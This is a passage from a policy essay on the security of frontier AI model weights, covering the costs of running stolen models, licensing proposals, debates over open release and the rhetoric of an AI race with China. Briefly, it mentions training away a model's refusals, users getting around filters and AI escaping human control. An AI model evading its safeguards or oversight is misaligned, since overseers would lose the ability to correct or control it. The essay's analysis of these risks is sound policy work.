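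The argument that theft destroys a careful lab's lead therefore needs some qualification. A rival with stolen weights catches up on the day of the theft, but must then build the next model with its own compute and staff or steal again. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) generalize this idea. They argue that as training becomes cheaper, more developers can reach any given level of performance, but each developer also gets more performance for its money. The biggest spenders may therefore reach new abilities first and stay ahead, even as older abilities spread. If so, stolen weights will soon be outdated, and a thief who is short of compute will struggle to replace them. This matters less to a thief who can break in repeatedly, and a lab that has lost its weights once may not know how to prevent a second theft.

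### What it costs to run someone else's model

The numbers look very different for a thief who only wants to use the model. BLOOM was a convenient test because its weights were public and it was about as big as GPT-3. Anyone who downloaded it was in much the same position as someone who had stolen a model of that size.

The weights came to 329 gigabytes. Cottier calculated that one rented server with eight NVIDIA A100 chips could hold them in memory, at about $10 an hour or $240 a day. In a day, it would produce roughly 150 million English words, which would have cost $4,000 through OpenAI's API at the GPT-3 price of two cents for about 750 words. The $10 rate required a three-month rental, so the minimum outlay was around $22,000. He estimated that developing a GPT-3 replica from scratch would have taken about $13 million of compute, with a range of $4 million to $36 million. Someone who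 already had the weights could run one copy for almost 150 years with $13 million.

He estimated that about 5,000 people could do this. The American workforce had about two million computer science graduates, and he assumed the same proportion elsewhere, which gives nearly 48 million worldwide. He took the top 1% and supposed that 1% of those had studied the right kind of machine learning and still remembered it. He allowed each of them three months of full-time work to get the model running.

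Nearly every step in this calculation is a guess, and some errors make the estimate too high while others make it too low. Most countries have fewer computer science graduates per head than the United States, so the starting number is too high. But a reader reported running Galactica, a model about two-thirds the size of BLOOM, in about five hours for $10, using free software from Hugging Face. Compared with three months, that suggests far more than 5,000 people could have managed it. Cottier's own range was 100 to 45,000, and he based the upper end on the number of BLOOM downloads.

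A shortage of talent limits the use of a stolen model only while the thief keeps it private. Cottier expected that if a model's weights became public by any route, including theft, someone would soon build an easy way to use them, as Hugging Face had done for BLOOM. Users would then need no special skill.

He also estimated the cost of a large propaganda campaign, much like the use Ladish and Heim had imagined for a stolen GPT-3. The campaign would produce as much text as 1% of the roughly 670 million messages posted on Twitter each day. With BLOOM on rented servers, the compute would cost about $450 a day, or $160,000 a year. Through OpenAI's API, the same text would cost about $1.9 million a year, if OpenAI allowed it. The campaign would also need around ten engineers and developers for three months, whose salaries would total $250,000, more than a year of compute for BLOOM.

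An earlier study had estimated that a similar campaign would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Cottier attributed most of the difference to that study's assumptions that the propagandist would buy older chips outright and store the model in a less compact form. He did not address whether BLOOM could write believable propaganda. The earlier study had concluded that GPT-3 would help human propagandists but could not replace them, and BLOOM's writing was probably worse.

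Someone without a model who wanted to run this campaign for a year would spend about $13.2 million on compute, nearly all of it on training. Stealing the weights would remove about 99% of that cost. Cottier's second example was a coding assistant that made a million programmers slightly more productive and would cost about $2 million a year to run. A thief would avoid around 87% of the first year's total. These figures come from the same study that found weights to be of little use for building a better model. Training took most of the money and skill, which kept out those who could not afford it but also meant that anyone who obtained a finished model would avoid most of the expense.

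Stealing a model is a bargain only while nothing comparable is available for free. From July 2022 a propagandist could legally download BLOOM, so stealing GPT-3 would have gained them only the difference in quality between the two. In November 2022 Cottier was 90% confident that no model clearly better than GPT-3 was yet available for anyone to download immediately, so the difference was worth something. It is bound to be larger for a frontier lab's newest model, which at first has no free equivalent.

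How much the obstacles matter also depends on the thief. A large state can easily afford $13 million, so stealing GPT-3's weights would have saved it time, possibly a year or two if it lacked the right engineers. A criminal group or a small extremist movement could not raise the money or assemble the team, but such groups are also the least able to break into a well-defended lab. They are more likely to get a model from someone else who has stolen it, and then they would not need the compute and talent that went into making it.

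### The correction of February 2023

Cottier first concluded that running a model was much cheaper than developing it, even on a large scale. His best guess was that the biggest worthwhile use of a GPT-3-like model would cost $2.6 million, or 20% of the cost of development. On 25 February 2023 he withdrew this conclusion. He now believed that the companies with the most successful language models used far more compute to serve users than to develop the models.

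Cottier had come across better evidence. Facebook had reported that 70% of the power capacity of its AI computers went to running models, 20% to training and 10% to experiments. At Google, running models took about three-fifths of the energy used for machine learning. The research firm SemiAnalysis claimed that OpenAI spent more in a week on answering ChatGPT's users than it had spent on training the model. Power is an imperfect guide to compute, as Cottier noted, but according to all three sources, running models took more resources than training them.

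The correction strengthens the objection for large-scale use. A thief who wanted to serve as many people as Google does would still have to pay perhaps three-fifths of Google's costs and would need data centres, so stolen weights alone would not have made anyone Google's equal. Running costs became a larger part of the argument when labs began to spend much more compute on each answer. The correction hardly affects the case of a thief who wants to generate propaganda or look for flaws in software, because the estimates for small uses stayed about the same.

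Cottier still thought that governments and labs should concentrate on limiting who could develop models. He argued that a developer has to find the money for training in advance and gets nothing for paying only half of it, whereas a company can start running a model on a small scale and expand as it earns. But stealing a trained model removes the large upfront payment and leaves only the cost of running the model, which the thief can keep as low as they like.

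Cottier still considered security worthwhile despite his findings. He advised governing compute first, since it mattered most, but he also wanted to limit the spread of datasets and algorithmic insights. He recommended that the top developers publish fewer of their important insights and strengthen their security against theft and leaks. His evidence from 2020 to 2022 supports the first recommendation much more directly than the second.

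His case for the second was mostly about the future. He was 70% confident that the three leading developers, which he took to be Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would become less open on average, because they wanted to protect their commercial advantage and feared misuse. Better models would be more tempting to steal and harder to get otherwise. He thought the most capable hackers would eventually find it cheaper to steal a leading model than to build an equivalent, and that this point might already have come. Ladish had given essentially the same answer on the EA Forum, but without an account of the costs. The objection was right that theft had played little part in the spread of GPT-3, but the conditions that explained this were disappearing.

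Cottier also expected some developers to keep publishing large models in reaction to the closed ones, and he named Meta as a likely one. He had noticed that any researcher Meta approved for access to OPT-175B could pass the weights on, although he had seen no sign that anyone had. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of a new family of language models, LLaMA, to approved researchers on similar terms, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Nobody had needed to break into Meta to get them. Hobbyists were soon running the smaller versions on their laptops.

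## 2023: The objection that security arguments justified closed development by a few firms

In March 2023, less than two weeks after the LLaMA leak, OpenAI released GPT-4 and disclosed much less about it than it had about GPT-3. The GPT-3 paper gave the model's size, design and training settings. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, architecture, hardware and training compute, and nearly everything about its training data and method. In half a sentence, OpenAI cited both competition and the safety implications of large models as reasons, without saying which mattered more.

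OpenAI withheld even indirect clues about GPT-4's training. One chart compares GPT-4 with smaller models to show that OpenAI had predicted its performance, but it gives each model's compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can't tell how much any of them used. OpenAI was more open about GPT-4's abilities and risks, publishing its exam results and a long account of what might go wrong. It also planned to give technical details to some outsiders, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

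OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret, a step beyond its closed release of GPT-3. This offered little protection against thieves, because anyone who copied the weights could work out the model's size and much of its structure from the file. It mainly hindered people who wanted to build a similar model, including competitors and academics.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that both reasons for the secrecy were self-evident, according to an extract on downes.ca. Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, he said the company had been "flat out" wrong before, because it made no sense to open-source something that would one day be extremely powerful. Tim Boucher, who quoted this answer on his blog, thought Sutskever had accidentally made a strong argument against letting a for-profit company control such a technology. Over the rest of 2023, other critics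 developed this argument to oppose the closed labs and the laws some of those labs were asking for.

### A licence to build frontier models

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked Congress for a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon said much the same, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. In July Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made the case in detail in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Eight of the 24 authors listed ties to OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. The group thanked Heim, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser for comments, so people who had campaigned for lab security had at least some part in the proposal.

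Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why rules about particular uses of AI would not be enough: dangerous abilities may appear without warning, developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a model after its release, and models spread quickly, which they called the proliferation problem. Because running a model costs far less than training it, many more people could misuse a leading model than could make one. A model might spread because its developer published it, someone stole it, or others reproduced it, which the group thought commonly took one to two years.

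Their own examples suggest that theft had mattered little so far. Of their five cases, one began with a developer publishing a model, two were independent replications, one was distillation, and the fifth, the LLaMA leak, was the closest to theft. But they expected well-equipped thieves to try harder as models became more useful and harder to make.

A thief can take a model before its developer releases it, so a government that checks models only at release may act too late. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested that governments might license development as well as release, on condition that developers protect their models from theft and assess the risks before each training run. They noted that the United States already has similar rules for experimental aircraft and for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens.

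This made information security a possible condition for being allowed to build a frontier model. Anderljung and colleagues also thought developers should perhaps not publish the weights of such models until they could show that release was safe. They quoted Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, who wanted a licensing system that would stop developers from freely sharing the most capable models around the world and require guarantees of security before deployment. Critics who objected to the limits on sharing often ended up opposing the security requirements too, because the two were proposed together.

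The proposal asked developers to report to regulators, let outside experts examine their models and protect whistleblowers, so it was not a plea for secrecy. Anderljung and colleagues thought licences could be excessive for the models of 2023. They also admitted that licensing might centralise power in the licensed companies, that governments might abuse it, and that the industry might capture its regulators.

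### Howard's argument

In 2019 Jeremy Howard could not decide whether OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-2, but by 2023 he had made up his mind. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued that licensing would bring about the disaster it was supposed to prevent. He was criticizing a paper that two of its authors had shared with him early, and a third, Yonadav Shavit, helped him strengthen his criticisms.

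He wrote that licences will be an unnecessary burden that society can live with if AI doesn't become the most powerful technology in history. He concentrated on the possibility that it does, in which case he expected events to unfold roughly as follows.

A model like GPT-4 is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, and nobody can guarantee that it will never cause harm. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model for any purpose. A developer who has to guarantee safety therefore can't release the model, and can only offer a service, such as ChatGPT, that gives customers limited, supervised access to it.

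People inside the company can still run the whole model without filters, study its activations, change its weights and retrain it as they like. Howard noted that in July 2023 outsiders could not get the weights of any major commercial model, and that companies let customers retrain only older, weaker ones. He thought this difference in access would grow, because a good model helps its owner build the next one.

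Power would then concentrate in a few companies. Licensing would make it harder for newcomers to catch up, and the board that granted licences could become the most powerful body in the world. A company whose private model handled most of what people read and wrote could influence what they believed.

Howard argued that anyone who wanted to compete would need full access. Some would buy it, as he thought training a frontier model cost around $100 million, which hundreds of companies and most governments could afford. Others would bribe, blackmail or trick employees into giving them the weights, or take jobs that let them reach the weights themselves. Governments, large companies and organised criminals would end up with the best models, while the law-abiding public used the restricted service. Howard expected such large differences in power to end in violence or submission, as he believed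 they had throughout history.

Howard thought governments could prevent this only by watching computers everywhere. Gamers owned more computing power than the AI industry was using, and they could pool it over the internet to train a model, as volunteers have pooled home computers for scientific projects. He preferred to let everyone have the models and regulate how people used them. Governments could punish harmful uses, require people to disclose when they connected AI to sensitive equipment, and secure things like DNA printers directly.

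The first step is right, and Anderljung and colleagues largely agreed with it. The claim that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it, is much weaker. Developers use their own models before release, and thieves can steal them during that period. Howard also assumed there was plenty of time, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. But by June 2026 Anthropic was restricting some uses of its models because recent ones could speed up their own development.

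### What Howard assumed about theft

Howard thought stolen weights would be extremely valuable, while the commenters of 2022, who objected to the same campaign, doubted that theft would change much. Publishing weights gives the public little if they are worth little without compute and talent, but a lab that loses weights as valuable as Howard believed has lost nearly everything that made it powerful.

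Howard agreed with Ladish and Heim on this point, but they concluded that labs should defend their weights much better, while he concluded that society shouldn't depend on a few labs keeping them.

Cottier's findings on GPT-3 support Howard's argument about criminals, who could have run a stolen model cheaply. They don't support his argument about companies that steal weights to compete, because those companies would still need chips and engineers to build a better model. Members of the public who downloaded the weights legally would need the same resources.

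Better security would make Howard's prediction about criminals less likely to come true, because fewer of them would get the models. But it would also leave even fewer people with full access, which was his other fear. Concentration of power is therefore a real drawback of protecting models well, at least when the protected model is far better than anything the public can download. Weak security is a poor remedy, because it benefits the people most willing to steal.

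### O'Keefe's reply

Cullen O'Keefe, then at OpenAI and one of the paper's lead authors, later replied that he and his colleagues had acknowledged every major point Howard raised. His first main publication in the field had been about the danger of advanced AI centralising power, and several co-authors had written about it too. He thought Howard had escalated the quarrel by comparing them to the opponents of the Enlightenment, but that the essay had also made people consider the trade-offs more carefully.

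He was more troubled by an exchange at a seminar. O'Keefe's side asked Howard whether he would still want to publish an AI system that turned out to be more like an atom bomb than like the right to vote. Howard replied that AI is not like an atom bomb. O'Keefe didn't object to that as an opinion, but pointed out that it left open what to do if Howard was wrong about a particular system.

Howard's argument has a serious gap. He supposed that AI would be powerful enough to upset the whole social order, but assumed that ordinary people could safely have unrestricted use of it because most of them are well-meaning. That is true only if the well-meaning majority can prevent the others from doing harm. His own example of a printer that might make a dangerous pathogen shows that this would sometimes require securing a great deal of equipment before anyone misused it.

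O'Keefe's claim that the paper had dealt with centralisation is less convincing. The paper gave the problem a short paragraph, which recommended action against abuses of market dominance and government support for wide access to low-risk AI systems. But Howard was worried about who would control the most powerful models, and access to low-risk ones doesn't address that. O'Keefe later agreed that the paper should have said more about centralisation.

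### Whether governments could enforce a licence

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had criticised licensing on more practical grounds in June 2023. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they argued that governments could not enforce it for long because training was getting cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard had fallen by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, then one of the best open language models, had needed 384 chips for two months, and they estimated that this cost less than $1 million. They argued that a licence might delay the spread of an ability by a few years, after which too many people could afford to build it.

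They also thought licences would give a handful of companies more market power and make several dangers worse. If thousands of products depended on one model, a single flaw would affect them all. Employers who used the same model to screen applicants might all reject the same person. A few companies would decide what chatbots could say and might sway users' opinions. These companies could also use their standing as licensed experts to dismiss critics.

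A law that governments can't enforce could still keep competitors out if honest companies obey it and others ignore it, which is close to what Howard predicted. But that requires a lawbreaker who can train a frontier model without anyone noticing. Falling costs make it easier to match older models this way, but they don't make it easy to match the newest one, because the leading labs are spending more as well.

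Kapoor and Narayanan added that computer security experts have learned to distrust "security through obscurity", or keeping a system safe by hiding how it works. Howard used the same argument. It is a good reason for labs to disclose their models' weaknesses, and it counts against the secrecy about GPT-4. It applies less well to weights. Security experts publish a lock's design so that others can find its faults, but they don't hand out the keys, and weights are like keys because someone who has them can run the model without the owner's permission.

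Licensing ran into other difficulties. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, compared it with US drug approval and found a poor fit in several respects. For instance, the product a regulator would approve is hard to define, and the risks are too uncertain to estimate with confidence. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (September 2025) still discussed model licensing as a proposal, and found that it would need careful drafting to survive a challenge in US courts.

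### Whether publishing weights spreads power

In November 2023, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues published *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, the fullest case for restricting some open releases. They agreed that open-source software had done a great deal of good and that the models of the day probably couldn't cause the worst harms. But they expected that some future models could, and recommended that developers not openly release those, at least at first.

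They argued that AI models differ from ordinary software in ways that favour attackers. When volunteers find a bug in a program, the fix is often simple. Flaws in a model take longer to understand and may have no reliable fix. A developer that has published the weights can't make anyone install a safer version, and people who want to misuse the model have every reason to keep the old one. They can also train away its refusals.

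Critics answered that closed models had weak safeguards too. Stella Biderman, in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, told a forum of American senators in late 2023 that the filters on commercial models did more to make them look safe than to make them safe. She said that companies regularly suspended the accounts of researchers who tested the limits of their models. Users did get around the filters, but a company that runs its own model can change a filter after it fails or close an abuser's account. It can do neither with a copy on someone else's computer. A company can also use this control against its critics, as the researchers' suspensions show.

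Seger and colleagues also examined the claim that publishing weights "democratises" AI. They thought it did most to help outside developers adapt a model to new purposes. It did less to help those developers build the next frontier model, because they lacked the money, chips and staff. It could even strengthen the company that published the model, which could absorb other people's improvements into its own products and hire developers who already knew its tools. Publication had the least effect on who made decisions about AI. Seger and colleagues noted that the choice to publish is itself an important decision, and that one company usually makes it.

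This is a better answer to Howard than O'Keefe's. Howard thought power would concentrate because good models help their owners build better ones. If the owners also have most of the chips, they will probably stay ahead even after publishing their models. The public would not gain equal power, but it would still gain a lot from unrestricted use of a current model, especially when the alternative is a service that one company can change or withdraw.

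Seger and colleagues suggested other ways to get the benefits of openness, including staged release, structured access and independent testing like the testing OpenAI had allowed before releasing GPT-4. A lab could favour friendly testers and researchers, so Seger and colleagues wanted a public body to decide who got access. They also wanted regulation to make sure labs responded to what testers found. Without such a body, their alternatives depended on the goodwill of the companies Howard didn't trust.

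### Would the companies have closed anyway?

The objection that security arguments justified closed development can mean either that they caused it or that they made it look respectable, and the two claims need different evidence.

The main companies would probably have stopped sharing in any case. When OpenAI launched its API in 2020, it put revenue first among its reasons. Analytics India Magazine's *Stop Questioning OpenAI’s Open-Source Policy* reports that Sutskever said the first priority in closing GPT-4 was staying ahead of competitors. The GPT-4 technical report mentions safety, but not theft, as a reason for withholding the details.

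Biderman gave the senators a clearer example: Minerva, a language model for mathematics that Google announced in June 2022 but did not let outside mathematicians use. Google then worked with several academics on Baldur, a model for formal proofs based on Minerva, and they lost access to it when the project ended. It is hard to imagine terrorists or foreign propagandists doing much with a system that solved maths problems. Yet Google kept Minerva closed, and EleutherAI and others had to recreate it. Biderman said that companies had stopped sharing research as a "financial decision".

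She also described companies that published their models' weights but kept the training data secret, which fear of weight theft can't explain. Biderman attributed this to legal risk, because American law was unclear about training on copyrighted text and a company that disclosed its data gave people evidence they could use to sue it. She said that every month she spoke to another organisation that wanted to be more open but feared the legal consequences.

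But profit doesn't fully explain why companies withhold or publish their models. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 before it had a language model to sell. Meta and the French company Mistral published weights while also trying to make money, so commercial pressure can favour either policy. A company that charges for access to its model loses customers if anyone can download it, while one that earns its money elsewhere may gain from free improvements and from weakening its rivals. In 2022, Altman had proposed publishing a small model to discourage competitors.

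Judging from the evidence, I think security arguments were mostly not the cause of closed release at OpenAI and Google, though we can't know exactly what those companies would have done without them. Cottier had expected the leading developers to become less open because of both commercial advantage and fear of misuse, and both motives were present in 2023. The second part of the charge is more plausible. OpenAI had publicly committed itself to sharing its research, and wanting to beat Google would have been an embarrassing reason to stop. Safety was easier to defend as a reason, and many employees sincerely believed it. Most of the safety reasoning concerned misuse and the growing power of AI, though, and only part of it came from the campaign against theft.

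The critics' allegations about motive grew stronger over time. In October 2023, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* said that openness makes technology safer and warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power. More than 1,800 people signed it, including Howard's ally Narayanan, Biderman and the security expert Bruce Schneier. The statement acknowledged that people could abuse open models and that its signatories disagreed about how to release them. It mainly opposed the idea that tight company control was the only way to protect society. This was easy to reject, since even Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to oversee the companies.

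Five months later Mozilla (2024) went further, claiming that the companies' talk of misuse hid an agenda to limit competition and oversight. Altman's request for licences fits this suspicion, because his company was well placed to get one. But people who stood to gain from open models also signed Mozilla's statement, including Meta's Yann LeCun, three people from Mistral and a representative of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Having something to gain doesn't make either side wrong. The dispute over Minerva is more informative because it concerns a particular model and how little danger there was in sharing it.

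### The argument in 2026

By 2026 the leading companies had stayed closed without a licensing law to protect them. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, blamed the incentives of a few organisations and the cost of frontier work. He put the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions of dollars. That estimate weakens Howard's claim that hundreds of companies could afford to enter the field. Howard had allowed for this in a footnote, writing that if training became too expensive, theft would be the only way left to compete.

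The dispute intensified in June, when Anthropic published a 319-page description of its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Willison (2026) highlighted the company's statement that it had begun limiting the models' usefulness for requests about frontier AI development. Users might not know when this was happening. Konwinski reported that many researchers criticised Anthropic for altering answers without telling people, and that the company reversed course. He objected most to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to make the decision itself.

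Anthropic was controlling what paying customers could do with a closed model, while its own researchers could still use that model to develop the next one. No one had stolen anything, and the weights were not at issue. This arrangement closely resembled the difference between insiders and outsiders that Howard had described three years earlier.

Anthropic had also written that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. A blogger who quoted this in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) found it convenient for a company that would keep earning billions during a pause. Howard responded with his own proposal in a Twitter thread, which Willison reproduced on 10 June. He wrote that the lab with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, and that everyone else should have access to it. He argued that the frontier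 would then stop advancing and the leading lab would not gain more power over everyone else. Howard said he did not want a slowdown himself, but that a lab that did should start with its own researchers.

The proposal exposes an inconsistency in the labs' position, but it wouldn't necessarily stop progress. A lab in second place could use the best model to build a better one, and the restriction would then pass to that lab. The rule would bring competitors closer together, and models could keep improving as the lead changed hands. It also depends on a ranking of models that outsiders know about, which would not have included Anthropic's Model 2. The company revealed that model in August 2026 but did not plan to release it.

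Even so, Howard's proposal shows that a lab can limit its own power without weakening its security. Outsiders could use the model through an API while the lab kept the weights secure. They would still lack the full access that Howard considered essential in 2023, but the lab would give up one of the main advantages of owning the model.

Konwinski wanted to reduce the labs' advantage by building a research commons to rival them, funded by public and charitable money, where scientists from universities and companies could work on frontier models without joining a closed lab. He accepted that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and he did not support openness at all costs. He admitted that the commons would not match the largest labs' budgets, but hoped it would find safety methods they had overlooked. If it trained models near the frontier, it would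 have valuable weights of its own to protect, and would have to decide who could download them.

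## 2022 to 2025: The objection that lab security feeds a race between nations

Ladish and Heim expected better security to ease the competition between AI developers. Some critics think it does the opposite, and they give two separate arguments. The first is that a campaign that names a foreign government as the likely thief encourages people to see AI as a contest between countries. The second is that, even if nobody mentioned China, better security would give both sides more reason to race because the winner could keep its technology to itself.

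### How AI became a national contest

The race narrative predates the campaign for lab security. In 2017 China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American defence and technology companies soon used the announcement to their advantage. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that year that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones.

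Two Cambridge researchers, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), objected almost immediately. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, they warned that either a real race or mere talk of one could lead developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They also looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage countries to work together. On their account, talk of a race can do harm even if there isn't one, because people who believe they are in a race may start to act accordingly.

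In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), of the research group AI Impacts, used a simple two-player game to examine the logic of racing. In an ordinary arms race, each player can spend one unit to build weapons, and a player with more weapons than the other takes the other's ten units. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. Grace then changed the game so that if anyone builds, everyone loses everything. In this version, a player never gains by building, even if the other player builds.

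Her third version is closer to what many AI researchers believe. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses everything, and otherwise the arms race goes on as before. A player who builds alone can expect to lose one unit, so if the other player waits, it is better to wait too. But if the other player builds, a player loses six units on average by building and ten by waiting, so it is better to build. With Grace's payoffs, building alone is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and building when the other player builds is worthwhile only if it is below 90%.

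The payoffs are made up, as Grace acknowledged, and a country may not know which game it is in. She meant to show that competition alone doesn't prove that a country should hurry. She also argued that the race seems obvious because people habitually simplify billions of strangers into "us" and "them", and expect the other side to race even where that would be against its interests. She repeated the point about competition in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), adding that people who are visibly racing may still be wrong to think that speed serves them.

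Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote about how people describe AI competition, and Grace asked whether to slow AI down. Neither attacked lab security, and Grace's list of ways to slow AI even included publishing less of the research that helps other labs. It is hard to find any critic before 2024 who applied the complaint about race rhetoric to protecting models from theft. The 2022 discussions of Ladish and Heim's post were closer to the other argument, about incentives.

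Critics also had less to object to, because Ladish and Heim didn't say that America had to win the race. They used Chinese hacking as an example, but their stated goal was to keep AI away from incautious developers of any nationality.

### *Situational Awareness* joins security to beating China

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays. He thought artificial general intelligence, or AGI, might arrive by about 2027, and that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could follow quickly and decide military competition between states. In one of the essays, *Lock Down the Labs*, he wrote that the labs were handing their secrets to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". He wanted the United States to protect those secrets as it protects the designs of its bombers and submarines.

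Aschenbrenner agreed with the sceptics of 2022 that stealing the best current model would achieve little. He thought GPT-4's weights were of limited use to China without the methods behind them. He was more worried about algorithmic secrets, which he thought could be worth as much as having ten to a hundred times more compute. By comparison, he guessed that American controls on chip exports raised the cost of compute for Chinese labs perhaps threefold. The labs had begun to withhold their methods from publication, but thousands of employees knew them and some talked about them at parties.

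Weights would matter later, once a model could do AI research by itself. Aschenbrenner's greatest fear was that China would steal such a model just as the model began to improve rapidly. China could then run its own automated research programme, and America's lead would disappear. He expected both countries to rush ahead and neglect safety.

He thought only the government could prevent this. Researchers would need security clearances and work in rooms built to stop eavesdropping. Data centres would have no outside connections and be guarded like military bases, and the National Security Agency would regularly try to break in. A security expert had told him that even a crash programme by a private company would probably fail to stop China if China made the theft its top priority.

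His historical example shows that this went far beyond locking up a file. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could be used in a nuclear reactor. German physicists made an error in their own measurements, had no published result to check them against, and chose a worse material. Fermi's results stayed secret because he did not publish them, and nobody had tried to break into his laboratory. Ladish and Heim had listed the Manhattan Project among the failures of security against spies.

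A month later the first detailed criticism appeared on the EA Forum. *Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, 2024) draws on securitisation theory, which studies how people come to treat something as a threat to survival that justifies breaking the normal rules. Its example is a foreign power station whose pollution kills ten people a year across the border. Nobody would expect the neighbouring country to bomb the power station, but if a missile from the same country killed five people, bombing the launch site would be a serious option, even though fewer people had died.

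Deogin relied on a 2023 study by Nathan Sears of dangers to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the hole in the ozone layer. Sears found that governments tended to fail when they treated the danger as a matter of national survival. After 1945, for example, they built nuclear arsenals instead of placing atomic energy under international control. They did better on the ozone layer, which they came to see as a threat to everyone. Deogin concluded that Aschenbrenner was pushing governments to treat AI as a matter of national survival. Once a government believes that its survival depends on having the best AI, it will race even without a serious competitor and will find a pause or a joint international project very hard to accept.

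As evidence, Deogin counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essays and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", three described a race with China, and only one clearly referred to the danger of AI to humanity. Deogin also extended the critique of race rhetoric to the theft of weights. Aschenbrenner feared that China would steal an automated researcher, and Deogin took this as a sign that he saw the main threat as China, while others saw it as the AI itself.

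Word counts are weak evidence, and the passage about theft is less damning in context. Aschenbrenner feared theft largely because it would leave no time to make superintelligence safe, and he called security the first line of defence against AI that escapes human control. But Deogin is right about the remedy, because Aschenbrenner's plan for safety requires America to be well ahead of China. A reader who accepts that plan will want America to go faster, at least until it has that lead.

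Others soon made the same connection. In late 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) said all the frontier labs were "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", and gave this as the reason for growing calls for government involvement, up to and including such a project. By then the objection applied to an argument people were actually making, one that could lead a person from worrying about stolen weights to supporting a national effort to build superintelligence first.

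### Whether China is racing

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject of his 2018 paper, arguing that the story of a race for decisive advantage was dangerous because it was inaccurate and could become self-fulfilling. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar critique, according to which the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West, and many of the people telling it stand to gain from investment or looser regulation. On this view, the real race to AGI is among mostly American companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh drew the same contrast in the title of *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

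There is decent evidence for this. According to a Transformer article that draws on its author's research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, China's main plan for AI focuses on using it throughout industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population, and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also made no concerted attempt to pool the country's compute, as a state project to build AGI would need to do. The leaders of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI do say they want to build AGI, but with much less money. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

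Published plans can't rule out a secret programme, and a government can change its mind. Still, in October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung judged in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they advised the United States to avoid provoking it. Aschenbrenner had written that the Chinese leadership probably did not yet take AGI seriously. He called this the "saving grace" of the labs' poor security because it gave them time to improve before the most determined spies arrived. Yet he was loudly telling the world, China included, that whoever got superintelligence first would dominate everyone else.

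However, a country doesn't have to be racing to AGI to steal from an AI lab. Chinese hackers stole from American drone companies for ordinary commercial and military reasons. Aschenbrenner's best example of AI theft was an engineer charged with taking code from Google by pasting it into a notes application and saving it as PDF files. A government that wants AI for its factories has good reason to copy the best models. Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism therefore weakens the claim that theft could make America lose a race for world domination, but not the ordinary case for keeping thieves out.

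There is also little sign that lab security created the race narrative. Most of the examples in Transformer's article concern other demands. Defence contractors invoked China to win larger budgets, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, paid for a website warning that a Californian bill on safety testing would let China take the lead. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, described the method: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for the Trump administration's AI plan, and did so in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

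Security campaigners face that temptation too, and some had links to the people making China policy. Open Philanthropy, where Zabel, Muehlhauser and Karnofsky had worked, funded both RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Transformer lists both among the organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on AI and China. (Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving.) Officials could therefore hear about stolen weights and about beating China from the same circle of experts, though this doesn't show that anyone used security as a pretext.

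The problem with the rhetoric is fairly easy to avoid. RAND defined its security levels by attackers' capabilities, regardless of their country, and a lab can adopt the recommended measures without believing that nations are in a race. The harder problem is whether the measures themselves change what countries and companies want to do.

### Whether secure weights raise the prize
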